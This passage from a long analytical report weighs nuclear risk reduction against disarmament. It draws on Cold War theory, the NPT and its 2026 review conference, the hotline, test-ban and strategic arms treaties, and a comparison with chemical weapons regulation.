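In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote that arms control should make war less likely, make it less destructive if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. They started from the premise that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that would ruin both, though each may fear that the other is about to strike. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to launch them first, and its opponent, knowing this, has a reason to launch even earlier. A government whose weapons would survive can wait and check whether a warning is false. The danger therefore depends a lot on whether the weapons could survive an attack, as well as on how many there are.

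By this reasoning, some cuts make war more likely. Suppose a country has 100 missiles on submarines that nobody can find and 100 at bases that an enemy could destroy in minutes. If it scraps the submarines, it has half as many missiles and a much stronger reason to fire them early in a crisis. If it scraps the bases instead, both sides are probably safer. Schelling and Halperin were willing to consider agreements that left the number of weapons unchanged or even increased the number of some kinds.

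Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, was also skeptical of total disarmament in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961). Governments arm because they have conflicts with one another, and both the conflicts and the knowledge needed to rebuild the weapons would remain after disarmament. Schelling later argued that this knowledge could make a disarmed world unstable. In a serious crisis, the first country to rebuild a few bombs would have an enormous advantage, so every capable country might rush to be first.

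Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who had worked on disarmament since the League of Nations, argued in *The Arms Race* (1958) that weapons create much of the fear that governments give as their reason for arming. Each side's new weapons alarm the other side, which responds with its own. He thought small restrictions could not keep up with this process, so he wanted a comprehensive disarmament treaty with inspections.

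Alva Myrdal, who had led Sweden's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, accused the superpowers of bad faith in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). She argued that both wanted to stay far ahead of everyone else, so they accepted restrictions that barely limited them. Examples were the 1963 test ban, which still allowed underground tests, and ceilings on arsenals high enough for the weapons they already planned to build. In her view, they could then present these agreements as progress, which eased the pressure on them to disarm while the arms race went on.

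Myrdal feared that arms control would pre-empt disarmament, but it could do so only if pressure for disarmament had a real chance of succeeding without it. The measures Schelling and Halperin proposed could lower the yearly risk of war, but did not guarantee that the risk would keep falling, as it would have to if states kept the weapons indefinitely.

### A promise to negotiate, and a ban

*When the cornerstone cracks* (Wunderlich and Bandarra, 2026) describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The promise comes mainly from the five states the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom.

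Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. It sets no deadline, numerical target or penalty, so a government can claim to comply as long as it says it is willing to talk. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding.

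The five states and their critics still disagree about whether those states are complying with the NPT. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a campaigners' bulletin, reports that France claimed full compliance at this year's review conference while announcing an "upward adjustment" to its arsenal. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association writes that none of the five can credibly claim full compliance.

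The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament. This looks like an interim arrangement, and the treaty originally ran for only 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire if disarmament stalled. Members agreed on 13 practical steps toward disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010, but Wunderlich and Bandarra report only limited progress afterwards.

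Frustration with this record contributed to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states negotiated in 2017. It forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another state station them on their territory. A state that has nuclear weapons can join if it agrees to destroy them on a fixed timetable. These obligations are far clearer than those in Article VI.

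However, no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. Its members had no nuclear weapons to destroy, so their compliance is weak evidence about the treaty's effect. Supporters mostly hope it will work indirectly, by making nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical weapons and putting pressure on the states that rely on them. If Myrdal was right that public pressure matters, this is a reasonable plan, but it gives nuclear-armed states no particular reason to act soon.

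### What governments propose

Most official discussion concerns measures short of abolition. In an April 2026 compendium from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Opatowski sorted proposals from more than 100 official documents into eight categories: arms control and disarmament, multilateral agreements, crisis prevention and management, transparency and confidence-building, doctrines and declarations, operational measures, the governance of technology, and outreach and research.

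The table shows where the five recognized nuclear powers and the states without nuclear weapons differ most.

| Area | The five put more weight on | States without nuclear weapons put more weight on |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenals | Arms control agreements | Cuts in deployed weapons and stockpiles |
| Multilateral agreements | The role of existing treaties and UN bodies | Progress on particular measures, such as nuclear-weapon-free zones |
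| Transparency | Doctrines and intentions | Regular, standardized reports on the number, type and status of warheads |
| Operations | De-targeting | De-alerting and secure command systems |

De-targeting means that missiles are not normally aimed at another country, although crews can usually restore the targets quickly. De-alerting means making weapons slower to launch, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. This gives leaders more time to discover that an alarm is false, but makes a rapid launch impossible. The five nuclear-weapon states seem to prefer de-targeting, which changes less about how they could fight.

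The five nuclear-weapon states favor some limits as well as safety measures. They regularly praise arms control agreements, but they have mostly negotiated them among themselves, at a pace they chose. China also sides with many non-nuclear states in calling for stockpile cuts that start with the largest arsenals, and it has backed promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that lack them. Both measures would require smaller concessions from China than from the United States.

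Despite their disputes, both groups want more dialogue about nuclear strategy, and both have repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five and some non-nuclear states also favor hotlines and advance notice of missile launches and large exercises.

Opatowski found that the number of working papers on risk reduction submitted to Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings rose between 2015 and 2024, and that more of them dealt only with that subject. Skeptics could take this as evidence that risk reduction is displacing disarmament, but it could equally be a response to the nuclear threats and tensions that grew over the same years. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to check whether papers on disarmament became fewer or less ambitious.

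### Neither a prerequisite nor a substitute

Opatowski writes that risk reduction is "neither a prerequisite, nor a substitute, for nuclear disarmament", in answer both to governments that say they must make the world safer before they can disarm and to those that might treat a hotline as fulfilling their obligation under Article VI. Brazil also rejected the idea of a prerequisite at the 2026 conference, arguing that there is no perfect political context for disarmament and that political decisions can change the context. A text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes a request that nuclear-armed states reduce risks, along with a statement that this is "in no way a substitute" for disarmament.

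The formula is clear enough about what governments owe one another, but it is less useful for predicting what they will do. Every government could sincerely accept it and still put less effort into disarmament after agreeing on easier measures, because officials have limited time and voters may feel reassured. In the carbon tax experiments, support for the tax recovered when researchers told people how little the weaker policy would achieve. The formula includes no similar information about how much nuclear risk would remain after the easier measures.

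The formula makes most sense for measures that leave arsenals intact, such as a hotline, which might distract from disarmament. Many states also count a treaty that removes half of all warheads as risk reduction, but such a treaty could hardly distract from disarmament in the same way.

Opatowski gives examples of states that see risk reduction as an interim step that can prepare for disarmament: Germany, Morocco, Spain, the United Kingdom, the five nuclear powers jointly, and the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six non-nuclear states that campaigns for disarmament. She cites Egypt, Iran and South Africa as examples of states that worry risk reduction could become a distraction from disarmament or a substitute for it.

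Egypt and South Africa are also members of the New Agenda Coalition, so they appear on both sides. A government can hold both positions if it believes that risk reduction could prepare for disarmament but doubts that the nuclear powers will use it that way. The disagreement is therefore partly about trust. Evidence that a hotline works would not settle it, but a nuclear power could address it by agreeing in advance on what steps would follow the hotline and when.

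### How much risk deterrence needs

Skeptics' more fundamental objection is that a government that relies on nuclear deterrence cannot want to remove all the risk. Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat to start a war that would destroy one's own country is hard to believe, but a threat to enter a crisis that might get out of control is more credible because nobody has to choose the disaster deliberately. The opponent backs down partly because neither side fully controls the danger.

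Suppose a rival would gain 1 by seizing disputed territory and lose 100 in a nuclear war. If the resulting crisis has a 2% chance of ending in war, the expected loss is 2 and the rival leaves the territory alone. If better communication cuts the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the attempt looks worthwhile. If crises then happen every five years instead of every fifty, the yearly risk of war rises from 0.04% to 0.1%, even though each crisis is a quarter as likely to end in war. This is risk compensation again, and it increases the total risk only if crises become more than four times as frequent. Leaders probably don't calculate this finely, and few would feel safe enough to provoke a nuclear power because they had a hotline to it.

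Ambiguity raises a similar problem, because a government that says exactly what would make it use nuclear weapons also tells its enemies what they can do without provoking a nuclear response. Opatowski reports that the five jointly accept that openness about doctrine reduces the risk of misunderstanding, but also say that ambiguity is inherent in some deterrence strategies. A government that believes this will only partly explain its policy, and will refuse to reveal where its submarines are, even if doing so might reassure others.

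Many non-nuclear states see deterrence itself as the problem. According to Reaching Critical Will, Indonesia argued at the 2026 conference that deterrence, even if it is said to prevent war, also sustains the conditions for escalation. NATO members replied that sharing American nuclear weapons with allies prevents proliferation because it gives the allies less reason to build their own. That argument has some merit, but it depends on the allies trusting the American promise to defend them, and several European countries are now openly discussing weapons of their own.

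The objection doesn't apply equally to every measure. A faulty radar or an unauthorized launch deters nobody, so governments can try to prevent both without weakening their threats. Nuclear and non-nuclear states have repeatedly said that the nuclear powers must prevent accidental and unauthorized launches. Advance notice of a test launch also gives away little. De-alerting and precise statements of doctrine are harder for these governments to accept, because they affect what an opponent expects in a crisis. Deterrence therefore seems to leave some risk that these measures cannot remove, though nobody knows how much. If that risk is too high to live with indefinitely, risk reduction cannot replace disarmament while governments rely on deterrence.

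The usual reply is that the weapons exist now and an accident could cause a catastrophe before they are abolished. Suppose abolition is twenty years away and the risk of nuclear war is 0.5% a year. The total risk until abolition is then about 9.5%, and halving the yearly risk cuts it to about 4.9%. Delaying abolition by another twenty years would cancel that benefit. Supporters of disarmament should therefore accept an effective safety measure unless they think it would roughly double the wait.

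The reply is weaker for measures that achieve little. A declaration that cuts the yearly risk by 5% would do more harm than good if it delayed abolition by more than about a year. Myrdal complained about agreements that changed very little, so someone could accept this reply and still agree with her.

Risk reduction may also need limits to work well. Opatowski reports that several states think risk-reduction measures would be much less useful without arms control agreements. The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range arsenals until it expired in February 2026. Under the treaty, the American risk reduction center, which exchanges messages with its Russian counterpart, handled about 24,000 notifications. The center can continue without the treaty, but the two governments no longer have to send it that information.

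### What the 2026 draft lost

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. The latest conference ended in New York on May 22, 2026, without a final document, like the two before it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the draft shrank from 13 pages to eight as the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, looked for wording that everyone could accept.

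| Subject | Earlier wording | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Talks among the five | Negotiations on disarmament, or urgent discussions | "Constructive dialogue" that might help future talks |
| New START | A direct call for talks on a successor | No direct call |
| Humanitarian harm | From "any use" of nuclear weapons | From "nuclear war" |
| Risk reduction | A measure leading eventually to elimination | "Strategic risk reduction" |
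| North Korea | Concern about its nuclear program | No mention |

Kimball says that the five methodically removed the language on negotiations and urgency. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the call for a New START successor was dropped. The United Nations' summary of the fourth revision notes that the disarmament section had changed the most.

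*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) treats the third and fourth changes in the table as the most important, though they may look minor. Replacing "any use" with "nuclear war" could imply that a single nuclear strike is acceptable if it doesn't lead to a larger exchange. Mexico objected that the known humanitarian consequences come from two bombs and thousands of tests, not from a nuclear war. The change to "strategic risk reduction" removed the link between risk reduction and elimination. The New Agenda Coalition warned that this would let the nuclear powers attach more conditions to disarmament, and said disarmament should not have to wait for "so-called strategic stability".

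Risk reduction stayed in the text while the commitment to disarm became weaker, which is close to what skeptics feared. But this doesn't show that including risk reduction weakened the commitment. The five might have rejected negotiations even if nobody had proposed risk reduction, and the weaker wording could be what was left after they refused everything else.

The draft also lost several safety measures. An earlier version, addressing the use of AI in nuclear decisions, had called for human control to be maintained "at all times". Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* found that the third revision replaced this with a general reference to discussing emerging technologies. Sethi and Samudra report that Russia had called the language on human control unnecessary. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the nuclear powers also removed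 mild requests for more transparency and accountability. If they resisted both disarmament and these measures, they were not offering generous safety measures as a substitute for disarmament.

Non-nuclear states did win one argument. The United States tried to remove support for the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the great majority of members kept that support in.

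### Why the conference failed

Viet said nobody had blocked consensus, because he saw there was none and never put the draft to a decision. He said more than one section had caused difficulties, but that a very important reason for the impasse was a sentence saying Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language critical of Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* notes that a specific reference to those attacks was removed in the first revision.

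Accounts differ on how much the dispute over Iran explains the conference's deadlock. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, says the conference deadlocked over this single regional issue. Chatham House calls it the primary cause but thinks something else might have broken the talks anyway. It adds that Russia, China and Iran also blocked a procedural agreement on improving future reviews. Kimball puts more of the blame on the American position. Sethi and Samudra blame the members collectively and see problems built into the treaty, while Wunderlich and Bandarra point to growing doubts about whether the review process is still worthwhile.

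These accounts partly explain different things. The dispute over Iran probably explains why no document was adopted, and the nuclear powers' resistance explains why the draft was so weak. Many non-nuclear states disliked the disarmament section, but there is little sign that they were about to reject the draft over it. If the United States and Iran had compromised, the conference might well have adopted a text with no commitment to negotiate. Supporters of disarmament could reasonably have considered that worse than adopting nothing.

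The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, is more hopeful. Its *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026) argues that support for risk reduction grew despite the lack of consensus. The institute has an interest in this conclusion because it promotes its own crisis communication system, but the earlier record offers the conclusion some support. Opatowski notes that the risk reduction passages did not prevent agreement in 2022 either. Governments can apparently agree on risk reduction in general terms much more easily than on what it should lead to.

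The failed draft would also have required the next conference, which is not until 2031, to hold structured discussions of the nuclear powers' reports on their own progress. This might have made Article VI slightly easier to enforce politically. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, written for UNIDIR in November, Khotcholava (2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

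## Nuclear weapons: what the agreements achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first two major agreements on nuclear danger in the summer of 1963, so the arguments about risk reduction and disarmament can now be tested against more than sixty years of results. Some agreements made crises easier to manage, others capped the number of weapons, and one eliminated a whole class of missile.

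### Hotlines, rules for ships and notices of launches

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link for text rather than speech. Under the agreement, each side has to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but neither has to send or answer messages.

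Opatowski reports that the superpowers used such links frequently during the Cold War. The best-known case is the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. This removed one possible reason for alarm, though nobody knows how Soviet commanders would have reacted without the message.

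The hotline made less difference in the war of October 1973. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces, to warn the Soviet Union against sending troops to the Middle East. A hotline helps a government that wants to reassure its opponent, but the United States wanted to frighten the Soviet Union. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. China and the United States agreed on a hotline in 1998, but in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

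The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 deals with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years, and sometimes collided. The agreement requires ships to keep clear of the other side's formations, and forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles or torpedo tubes at passing ships. Officers from both navies meet every year to review complaints. American officers reported fewer serious incidents afterwards, and in October 1973 about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean without a clash. But the agreement doesn't settle who may sail where. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

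The two governments agreed in September 1987 to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine notices, for example of missile launches. The centers are meant to prevent crises rather than manage them, so there is little evidence of their use in one. According to Opatowski, the United States credits the hotline's success with leading to the centers. The hotline therefore led to another risk-reduction measure, but this does not show that it led to a limit on weapons.

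A notice also has to reach the radar crews. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin.

### The test ban of 1963

On August 5, 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water but allows them underground. The same three governments had spent almost five years trying to negotiate a ban on all tests. The treaty is therefore the best case in nuclear history for studying pre-emption.

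The table shows how many tests the three countries carried out each year. The figures are from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which reproduces them from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

| Year | In the atmosphere or under water | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 50 | 5 |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 58 | 11 |
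| 1962 | 117 | 60 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 |
| 1964 | 0 | 56 |
| 1965 | 0 | 53 |
| 1966 | 0 | 66 |
| 1967 | 0 | 59 |
| 1968 | 0 | 73 |

The three countries carried out 537 tests in the ten years to the end of 1963, a quarter of them underground, and 566 in the next ten years, all underground. The treaty changed where they tested but did not reduce the number of tests.

The two years without tests came from a voluntary moratorium, which began in November 1958 with no treaty or inspectors. While it lasted, it did more to stop testing than the treaty did later. But the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and more tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. The treaty prohibited much less, but the three countries have kept to its ban on atmospheric tests ever since.

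The treaty succeeded as a public health measure. Explosions in the atmosphere had spread radioactive fallout over whole continents. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a US government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from testing peaked in 1963 at about 5% of the natural background dose, and has since fallen by more than 90%. But France and China did not sign, and together they exploded another 69 devices in the atmosphere, the last in 1980. Underground tests also sometimes leaked radioactive gas and dust, and the National Security Archive (2013) reports that some of it crossed borders.

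The treaty did much less to restrain the arms race. Burr and Montford conclude that it helped the superpowers develop weapons, because it made underground testing routine. The comprehensive ban did not open for signature until September 24, 1996, 33 years later. From 1964 to 1996, the nuclear powers carried out about 1,450 tests, 70% of all the tests in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The comprehensive treaty is still not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not, yet only North Korea has conducted nuclear tests since 1998.

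### Did the partial ban prevent a full one?

The historian Paul Boyer argued that the treaty took away public pressure. His *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by 1965. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded in 1964 when only 25 turned up.

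Boyer writes that people welcomed the treaty as the start of a process that would eventually free the world from nuclear danger, not as a full ban. In 1963 they seem to have trusted governments to take the next step without public pressure. Raimi's advice to present a small measure as a step toward a larger goal may therefore not be enough to prevent pre-emption.

Talks on limiting missiles started in 1969. A critic in The New York Review of Books complained in 1970 that they could and should have started in 1963, when relations were at their best.

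However, the treaty was only one of several changes in those years. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed the new mood in January 1964 and also attributed it to the end of the Cuban crisis and signs of friendlier relations with Moscow. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that many activists were exhausted. The Vietnam War then gave the rest a more urgent cause. The two polls were six years apart, so they cannot separate the treaty's effect from the effects of these other events.

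Outside the United States, the timing fits the pre-emption argument less well. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013) estimates that 200,000 people in 13 countries joined anti-nuclear marches in the spring of 1962, and that half a million in 20 countries did so in 1964, after the treaty. The movement collapsed only in the later 1960s. If the treaty had reassured people everywhere, the marches should have shrunk at once.

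There is also good evidence that the two sides could not have agreed on a full ban in 1963, mainly because they disagreed about inspections. Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But scientists could not always distinguish a small test from an earthquake using instruments alone, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Burr and Montford report that by the end of 1962 Khrushchev was open to two or three visits a year. American officials thought eight to ten would deter cheating, and President Kennedy was prepared to consider six or even five.

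The two sides were close on the number of visits, three against five, but they had not agreed on what the inspectors would be allowed to do. Khrushchev also hated the idea of having inspectors at all, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Kennedy needed the Senate to approve any treaty, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, would have defeated it there. The Chiefs wanted to go on testing in every environment.

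Khrushchev had refused a partial test ban for years and accepted the idea only in mid-1963, after talks on a full ban had failed. The partial treaty therefore did not displace a full ban that was about to succeed.

But the partial treaty may have made a full ban harder to get later. To win the Joint Chiefs' support for ratification, the White House had to commit to further testing. The treaty also removed the fallout that had been getting into people's milk, and with it their most personal reason to care whether testing continued. Caring less was more reasonable than the false hope people placed in the green energy nudge, because the treaty did solve the problem that had worried many of them most.

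The treaty probably weakened the pressure for a full ban, although nobody can say by how much. Stronger pressure seems unlikely to have produced a full ban in the 1960s, since neither Khrushchev's dislike of inspectors nor the Joint Chiefs' wish to test depended on the treaty. Waiting for a full ban would also have meant more fallout every year. If the three countries had kept testing in the atmosphere at even half the rate of 1962, they would have exploded nearly 600 more devices within ten years.

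### Caps, cuts and elimination

| Agreement | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | About 1,700 American and 2,350 Soviet missile launchers | Both sides kept to it after its five years ran out |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | It never entered into force, but both sides largely observed it until 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991; the treaty ended in 2019 |
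| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Both sides met the limits by 2001; the treaty ended in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | The treaty ended in February 2026 |

The agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) support Myrdal's complaint that the superpowers accepted only limits that barely affected them. SALT I froze missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. It did not limit warheads, and both sides were learning to put several on one missile. The number of warheads on their long-range weapons more than doubled during the 1970s. The agreement did at least stop both sides from adding launchers, and a companion treaty restricted missile defenses, which might otherwise have given each side a reason to build more missiles.

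The INF Treaty went much further, because it eliminated a type of weapon that both sides had recently deployed. It also gave inspectors access to missile bases, and Americans monitored the gate of a Soviet missile factory around the clock. In 1963, the Soviet government had been unwilling to accept more than three inspections a year, but 24 years later a different Soviet government accepted these terms. The main change was in Moscow, where Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race and had less to hide, which suggests that a new government may accept limits that an earlier one refused.

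Even so, the treaty eliminated missiles but not their nuclear devices, which each side could remove before destroying the missiles. Inspections ended in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. It dismantled its six finished bombs around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Two years later President F. W. de Klerk publicly disclosed the program, and international inspectors checked its records. No treaty had required any of this. The war in Angola was winding down, the Soviet threat was fading, and the white minority government was preparing to give up power. South Africa's example proves that elimination is possible, but it offers little guidance on how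 to persuade a country that still feels threatened.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. In *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that it had fallen 83% to 12,187 by January 2026. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow for the cuts since the end of the Cold War.

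The treaties probably deserve only part of the credit for the cuts in nuclear weapons. They limited missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them, but none required either country to destroy a warhead. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or any means of verification. Nobody outside Russia can be sure how far Moscow carried out its part. The large cuts also came when the two countries had stopped expecting to fight each other, so their existing willingness to cut may explain much of the treaties' apparent success. The treaties did let each side check that the other was also reducing its weapons, which presumably made it easier to continue.

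The number of warheads has fallen by 83%, but the likelihood of a nuclear war and the number of people it would kill may not have fallen by the same proportion. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are still on high alert, which is more than enough to destroy every large city in the countries that own them.

The decline may also be nearly over. The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025, to 9,745, although part of the increase reflects a new assessment of Russian forces. China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620.

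New START lost its force in stages. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's caps for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had not formally replied when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. A week later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the caps for as long as the United States did, so the limits are now voluntary and no longer backed by inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the treaty's expiry left long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972.

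### Whether risk reduction came before, after or instead of limits

In 1963 the superpowers signed the hotline agreement about six weeks before the test ban. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on May 25 and SALT I on May 26. In 1987 they agreed on the risk reduction centers less than three months before they signed the INF Treaty.

The agreements were signed too close together for their order to show that risk reduction helped bring about limits. Better relations probably produced both. But the dates are evidence against the claim that risk reduction replaced limits during the Cold War, because governments willing to agree on one kind of measure were usually willing to agree on the other.

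The pattern changed in 2026. On the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contacts, suspended since 2021. On November 19, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they made no commitment to reduce their arsenals and gave no date for the dialogue to start.

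Risk reduction continues now that the limits have ended, but the limits did not end because anyone thought talking was enough to replace them. American officials objected that New START left out Russia's short-range weapons and all of China's, while China refuses to negotiate until the United States and Russia have made deeper cuts. The three countries could still agree on risk reduction. It would become an obstacle if the promise of dialogue made it easier for them to put off negotiating a new treaty, but it is too early to tell whether this has happened.

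In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball notes that the five recognized nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He wants them to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate. Like the dialogue, a freeze would be an interim measure, but it would also limit the arsenals, so they would be no larger if the negotiations failed.

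### What 81 years without nuclear use can establish

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk of nuclear use were the same every year, p, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would be (1 − p)^81. This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6%, and smaller for any higher p. The upper limit on the annual risk is therefore about 3.6% at 95% confidence.

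An upper limit of 3.6% a year offers very little reassurance, because at that rate the chance of nuclear use within the next century would be about 97%. The record is also consistent with much lower risks, but bringing the upper limit down to 0.1% a year would require about 3,000 years without nuclear use.

The record is even less useful for judging a particular agreement. There were 18 years without nuclear use before the hotline and 63 years after it. The same calculation gives an upper limit on the annual risk of about 15% for the first period and 5% for the second, but the limits differ only because the second period is longer. The record would look the same whether the hotline cut the risk by nine-tenths or did nothing. This is also true of SALT, START and the INF Treaty.

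Near misses provide some of the missing information. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. The hotline had been working for twenty years, but it played no part. If Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide how to respond, although they might well have doubted it themselves.

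It is hard to estimate the annual risk of a nuclear launch from that night. If such an alarm happens once in twenty years and one in fifty leads to a launch, false alarms add 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk. If one in two leads to a launch, they add 2.5 percentage points. The 81 years without nuclear use cannot rule out either figure.

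## Six other technologies: rules on use, moratoria and bans

Chemical weapons, landmines, autonomous weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, asbestos and recombinant DNA are useful to compare with nuclear weapons because their regulation developed so differently from one case to the next. Some weak early measures led to a ban within a few years, while others stayed in place for most of a century. For recombinant DNA, a moratorium came first and safety rules replaced it. These cases were chosen for their variety, so they show what can happen, but the proportion that ended in a ban doesn't show how often early measures lead to one.

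### Chemical weapons: a ban on use, then elimination

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. At a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in 1925, the United States proposed a ban on exporting chemical weapons, but states without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them vulnerable to states that could make their own. The conference agreed instead on the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but lets states make and store them. Many members also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they had promised only not to use gas first.

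Both sides in Europe held large stocks of gas during the Second World War, and neither used them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably mattered at least as much as the protocol, because governments that expected no retaliation did use gas. Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1988 an Iraqi gas attack killed as many as 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja.

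Diplomats argued openly about pre-emption in the late 1960s, when Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because it looked easier to get. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states objected that this would reduce the pressure to ban chemical weapons. They accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 includes a promise to keep negotiating on chemical weapons in good faith. Like the similar promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has no deadline, and governments took another 21 years to fulfill it.

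The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, 68 years after the Geneva Protocol. It bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, requires members to destroy their stocks, and gives inspectors access to military and industrial sites. By 1993 the Cold War was over, and the Soviet government had accepted inspections on its territory. Iraq's attacks had shown that a ban on use was not enough. Gas was also of little value to armies that had nuclear weapons and faced troops in protective suits. The chemical industry, which wanted to protect its reputation, helped design the inspections.

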